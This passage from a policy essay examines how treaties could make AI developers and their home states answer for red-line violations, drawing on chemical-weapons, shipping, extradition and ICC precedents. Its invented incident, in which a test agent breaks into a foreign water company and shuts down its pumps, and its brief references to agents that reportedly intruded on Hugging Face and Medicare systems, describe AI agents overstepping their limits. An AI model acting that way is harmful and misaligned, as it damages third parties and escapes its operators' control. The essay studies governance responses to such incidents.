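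It is doubtful that paying to shield a developer from penalties would lead a government to demand better test environments. The ministry that pays the subsidies may have no authority over the laboratory. Officials may value speed more than the expected cost, especially for a military model. Managers who count on a rescue may also become less careful before anyone inspects them. The Russian state paid billions to protect its companies and did not give up Crimea. Giving up territory is a far larger concession than demanding better test environments, so Crimea is a hard case, but it shows that paying to shield companies does not by itself change a government's mind.

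### Whether to exempt state developers

Outside states could avoid a confrontation by exempting government-owned developers, but the effect would depend on how much government ownership qualified. If any shareholding were enough, the developer in the example could sell a small stake to a friendly state fund and avoid the $400 million it can expect to lose in penalties for skipping the precaution. China already uses stakes of this kind, called "golden shares", which are about 1% of a company and come with influence over it. A state-backed fund took one in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021.

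If the exemption required majority ownership, few governments would buy half of a company worth $100 billion to avoid an expected loss of $400 million. A government that already wanted control for military reasons might do so, with the exemption as an added benefit. The exemption would also give state-owned developers an advantage over private rivals that had to pay for precautions.

Sanctions can push ownership towards the state even without an exemption. The United States wanted the businessman Oleg Deripaska to lose control of En+, the Russian parent company of the aluminium producer Rusal. It lifted its sanctions on En+ in January 2019, after he reduced his stake from about 70% to under 45%. VTB, a Russian state-owned bank, increased its stake by taking over some of his shares.

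Treating state-owned developers like private ones would remove the incentive to nationalise, but it would also give up some of the advantages of punishing developers instead of states. A government is likely to see a freeze on the assets of its own bank or research institute as an attack, and it could retaliate as it would against sanctions on the whole country. The US case against Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, strained relations between the two NATO allies for years.

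Punishing the developer still has other advantages when a state owns it. As with a private developer, an outside state can fine Sberbank under its own law without proving a breach by Russia, and the fine disrupts trade less than sanctions on the whole country would. If the owner covers the loss, it falls on a government that can order better precautions, a power many private shareholders lack.

The developer's activity is therefore a better guide than its ownership to whether outside states should target the developer or its government. A state-owned company that sells a chatbot abroad can face the same fines and market bans as its private competitors. Treating a military laboratory with no foreign customers or assets as separate from its government would achieve little. Outside states would do better to address the government directly, since Articles 4 and 7 give them a stronger legal claim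 against it.

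## Treaty rules on who punishes whom

Today each outside state decides for itself whether to punish a foreign developer, and the home state decides whether to resist. A treaty on AI red lines could settle in advance who acts first and what the others may do. It could do this in three ways.

| Arrangement | Who punishes the developer | Existing model | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home enforcement | Its home state, under a duty to the other members | Chemical Weapons Convention, Resolution 1540 | The home state may do nothing |
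| Direct enforcement | Any outside state that can reach it | Port inspections of foreign ships | Several states may punish the same crossing, and the home state may retaliate |
| Backup enforcement | The home state first, and outside states only if it is unwilling or unable to act | International Criminal Court | Someone has to judge the home state's good faith |

### Making each state police its own companies

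The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, is the clearest model of domestic enforcement. Article VII requires each member to pass penal laws that prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. Members must also apply those laws to their citizens abroad, but not to their companies abroad. An AI treaty that copied this rule would need to extend it to AI companies that run tests in other countries.

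Penalties under the Chemical Weapons Convention may be criminal or administrative, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. A government could therefore meet a similar duty to penalise AI violations by imposing regulatory fines, which often require no proof of a guilty state of mind. Each member must also set up a national authority and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed. Companies must report to that authority the information their government has to declare, according to the OPCW's checklist for legislators. AI developers could report incidents in the same way.

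Japan had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it when members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan until parliament passed a law weeks later.

Copying a treaty's broad wording into criminal law can also lead prosecutors to apply it to conduct it was not meant to cover. The model text for national laws repeats part of the convention's first article almost word for word. American prosecutors used a similarly broad law against Carol Anne Bond, who had smeared chemicals on a doorknob to hurt her husband's lover, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law did not cover her. A national law that simply banned "power-seeking" by AI would carry the same risk.

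Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004, extends domestic enforcement duties to states that never joined a weapons treaty. Every UN member must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private parties that make, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also control exports of related materials and penalise violations.

States have carried this out unevenly. By 2022 all but a few had reported on their laws at least once, but many still lacked working controls on the export, transit or financing of sensitive goods. Some were willing but lacked money and trained staff. A Security Council committee follows their progress, but it cannot penalise a government that passes no law. The chemical weapons treaty has a similar gap. By the early 2020s, only about six in ten members had laws covering all the basic measures.

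### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and became a national hero for helping to build its nuclear bomb. He and a network of suppliers also sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 Western officials had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where they found centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's permission. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan remained under house arrest until a court freed him in 2009, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. His confession cleared senior officers, but how much they knew is still disputed.

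Other countries were not much harder on his associates:

- Malaysia held B. S. A. Tahir, who had managed much of the business from Dubai, for four years without trial and then released him.
- South Africa gave the engineer Gerhard Wisser an 18-year sentence and suspended all of it.
- Switzerland convicted Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco in 2012, after the government had destroyed much of the evidence. The sons had reportedly helped the CIA. They had already served most of their sentences of 50 and 41 months while awaiting trial, and their father's sentence was suspended.

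The United States sanctioned Khan and a dozen associates in January 2009, five years after his confession, when sanctions could do little more than send a signal.

Resolution 1540 was partly a response to the Khan affair. Pakistan, then a member of the Security Council, voted for it and later that year passed an export control law with prison terms of up to 14 years. The law was an improvement, but it still left Pakistan's government to decide whether to prosecute another national hero like Khan. A government that regards its leading AI developer as a strategic asset would be similarly tempted not to prosecute. However, Khan sold the technology deliberately, and a government may find it easier to penalise a company for an accident than to jail the man credited with building its nuclear bomb.

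### Inspecting other countries' ships

Shipping has the best working example of direct enforcement. The state whose flag a ship flies is responsible for its safety, but some flag states are lax. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, European governments agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it, and can ban ships they have repeatedly detained.

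This suits accidents well. The inspector does not have to prove that anyone meant to sail a leaky ship, and the owner bears the penalty, which ends when the ship is repaired. Port states also share inspection results and inspect ships more often if they sail under flags with poor records.

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to entering a port is selling its models in a country. That country's regulators could test the models and keep them off the market until the developer fixed them. Like any market ban, this would not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

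### Prosecute or extradite

Many treaties on serious crimes stop suspects from finding a safe haven. Under the 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking, a state that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors, wherever the hijacking happened. Under a similar AI treaty, if an executive wanted in Australia were found in Italy, Italy would have to do one or the other. The United States could refuse to extradite an American executive, but would then have to submit the case to its own prosecutors.

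The duty to prosecute or extradite can take a long time to produce a conviction. Chad's former president Hissène Habré moved to Senegal in 1990. Belgium sought his extradition under a clause in the UN torture convention, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice told Senegal to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

A suspect's home state can also use the choice to keep control of the case. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. When Britain and the United States accused two Libyan agents, Libya argued that a 1971 aviation treaty entitled it to try them at home. Britain and the United States did not trust a Libyan court to judge Libya's own agents, and the Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992. In 1999 Libya handed the men to a Scottish court sitting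 in the Netherlands, which convicted one and acquitted the other.

States cannot extradite a company, so the closest equivalent would be to require a developer's home state either to penalise the developer or to give its records to a state that will. This would at least stop the home state from both closing its own case and withholding the evidence.

### Outsiders as a backup

The ICC's complementarity rule is the model for backup enforcement. The court must leave a case to a state that is dealing with it, unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely to carry out the investigation or prosecution". Judges look for three signs of unwillingness: proceedings meant to protect the suspect, unjustified delay, and a lack of independence or impartiality. A state is unable to act if, for example, its courts have collapsed or it cannot get hold of the accused. Libya lost its claim to try Saif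 al-Islam Gaddafi partly because a militia was holding him.

A home state usually has the best access to a developer's staff and records, so it makes sense for that state to act first. The arrangement also spares a developer several overlapping punishments, and could make other members honour a penalty that the home state reduced for self-reporting.

However, it is very hard to prove that a state is protecting someone. The ICC prosecutor concluded in 2020 that there was a reasonable basis to believe British soldiers had committed war crimes against detainees in Iraq. British investigators had examined thousands of allegations, with almost no prosecutions. The prosecutor still closed the case because she could not establish that Britain had set out to protect the soldiers. A home state that investigated an AI developer at length and charged nobody would probably pass the same test.

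### What AI proposals say about companies

Several proposals for AI agreements would leave the punishment of companies to their home states. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. In one version, a country would qualify by licensing developers, large training runs and large data centres, and by showing that it could enforce its rules. Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified ones and could refuse to sell them chips. The home state would still impose any "legal penalties" on a developer.

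The plan pressures lax governments, but it is much less precise than punishing a developer. If a country lost its certificate because of one company's negligence, careful companies there would lose foreign customers too, which would give them a reason to lobby for better enforcement. But other countries might hesitate to shut out all American or Chinese AI over one laboratory's failure.

Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. They admit that the scheme could collapse if a large market left. To support using trade, they cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which found that treaties with enforcement tied to trade and finance were the most likely to work.

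They also consider making trade conditional on letting foreigners monitor developers directly. They expect this to be controversial because it would apply a state's laws outside its territory, and they warn that it could make certification less attractive.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. The treaty would ban research that brings superintelligence closer and training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Under Article IX, each member must "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations" from forbidden research. The penalties must be proportionate and strong enough to deter, but the article does not specify whether a company should face a fine, closure or the prosecution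 of its managers.

Article XII of the draft also allows direct enforcement against any "State or other actor" that is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. It lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans as steps that should normally come before "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, but the wording does not clearly cover the milder steps. A state that disabled a developer's data centre might therefore have better protection against reprisals than one that froze the developer's bank account.

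Under Article II, unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a developer's actual intent would hardly matter. This avoids the difficulty of proving intent, but it treats a developer that miscounted its computing operations like one that was racing for superintelligence.

The draft also gives the United States and China a veto over much of its enforcement. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which can approve a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) only if its members agree unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own developers.

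Other proposals treat enforcement more briefly:

- Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, leave enforcement out altogether, including penalties for companies, and assume that the likely cheats are well-resourced states.
- Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects a violation to lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, but considers reputation the main reason for states to comply. The countermeasures Finke describes are aimed at states rather than companies.
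- Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would let an international network of government AI safety institutes pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable.
- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would have regulators seize illicit chips and fine data centres. Such a fine could fall on a cloud company that merely rented its computers to the developer.

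### Telling whether the government was involved

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses how outsiders could tell whether a government had backed a company's violation, and suggests requiring governments to report violations. A government should usually notice a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do. Reporting the company would therefore suggest that the company is to blame, while failing to report it would suggest that the government was complicit.

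This is sensible for the intended activity, which uses thousands of AI chips for months and is hard for a government to miss. It would work badly for a brief intrusion like the Medicare one, which even OpenAI missed at the time. A government could also report a company that had acted on its secret orders and let the company take the blame. The treaty could reduce false accusations by starting the time limit only when the government knew, or should have known, of the crossing. Even then, silence alone would not meet the legal tests for attributing the company's conduct to the state.

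### One incident under backup enforcement

Suppose 40 states agree that no AI system may take control of critical infrastructure without permission. A developer in Country A tests an agent, which breaks into a water company in Country B and shuts down its pumps for a day. Nobody at the developer intended this. The treaty might set out the following steps.

| Step | Deadline | Where it could stall |
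| --- | --- | --- |
| B notifies A, which acknowledges the notice and then gives a first explanation | 36 hours, then 5 days | Nobody knows whose agent it was |
| A orders the developer to keep its records and stop similar tests | 7 days | A has no law that allows this |
| A investigates and decides on a penalty | 6 months, with one extension of 3 months | A keeps the case open while the developer releases new models |
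| Independent reviewers decide whether A acted genuinely | 2 months | A withholds the records as state secrets |
| Outside states begin measures against the developer | 1 month after an adverse finding | They fear retaliation |
| Reviewers check the repairs and end the measures | 1 month after the developer applies | Rivals gain from keeping the measures in place |

The first two deadlines come from the dispute procedure drafted by Scher and colleagues, although that procedure is for complaints against states. These deadlines are realistic only if B knows whom to notify. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If B did not know, the treaty could require every member to ask its developers to search their records, as Anthropic searched its own.

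Up to a year could pass before any outside state acted, which is a long time in AI. The early order to stop similar tests therefore matters more for safety than the eventual penalty. If A did not issue that order within seven days, outside states could be allowed to bar the developer's new releases during the investigation. For uncertain cases, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in a similar way, from requests for clarification to closer inspections, temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties.

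The reviewers would need to decide by majority and include nobody from A or B. World Trade Organization members designed their dispute system so the losing country could not veto a ruling on its own. But the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases. The AI treaty should therefore name substitute reviewers in advance.

Suppose A stages a lenient trial. Prosecutors charge the developer only with reporting late, the company pleads guilty, and the judge fines it $500 million and seals the evidence. That fine is far too small to deter the developer in the earlier invented example, where the $200 million precaution pays for itself only if the developer expects to lose at least $6.7 billion for each crossing traced to it. If an honest home state were certain to impose a loss that large, it would not need outside help.

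If the reviewers detect three in ten lenient trials, and outside states then have an 80% chance of raising the total loss to $10 billion, the expected loss is only about $2.8 billion. The precaution then saves the developer about $83 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it. The reviewers would have to detect about four in five lenient trials to make the precaution worthwhile.

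They are unlikely to manage that if they have to prove what A's government intended, as the ICC prosecutor found with Britain. The treaty could instead set conditions that can be checked against the records: that investigators examined the test logs and interviewed the people who ran the test, that the penalty was comparable to what A imposes for similar harm at home, and that an independent expert has confirmed the developer fixed the fault. If A failed any of these conditions, outside states could act without calling its judges corrupt. They should deduct any fine the developer has already paid from the penalty they impose.

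The measures could start with a published list of repairs and a 30-day deadline. If the developer missed it, members could bar its new models from their markets and impose a suspended supply ban like ZTE's. Later measures would include asset freezes, a full ban, and travel bans on executives who had blocked the repairs. A would have to promise in the treaty not to retaliate against measures that the reviewers had approved. A powerful state might break that promise, so members would do better to act together than to leave B to act alone.

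The developer should be able to end the measures by showing that it has made the listed repairs, even if A's government still disputes the finding. Requiring a unanimous vote to lift the measures, as the US does for removal from its Entity List, would let one rival state keep a competitor out of the market. The measures could instead expire after a year unless a majority of members found that the fault remained.
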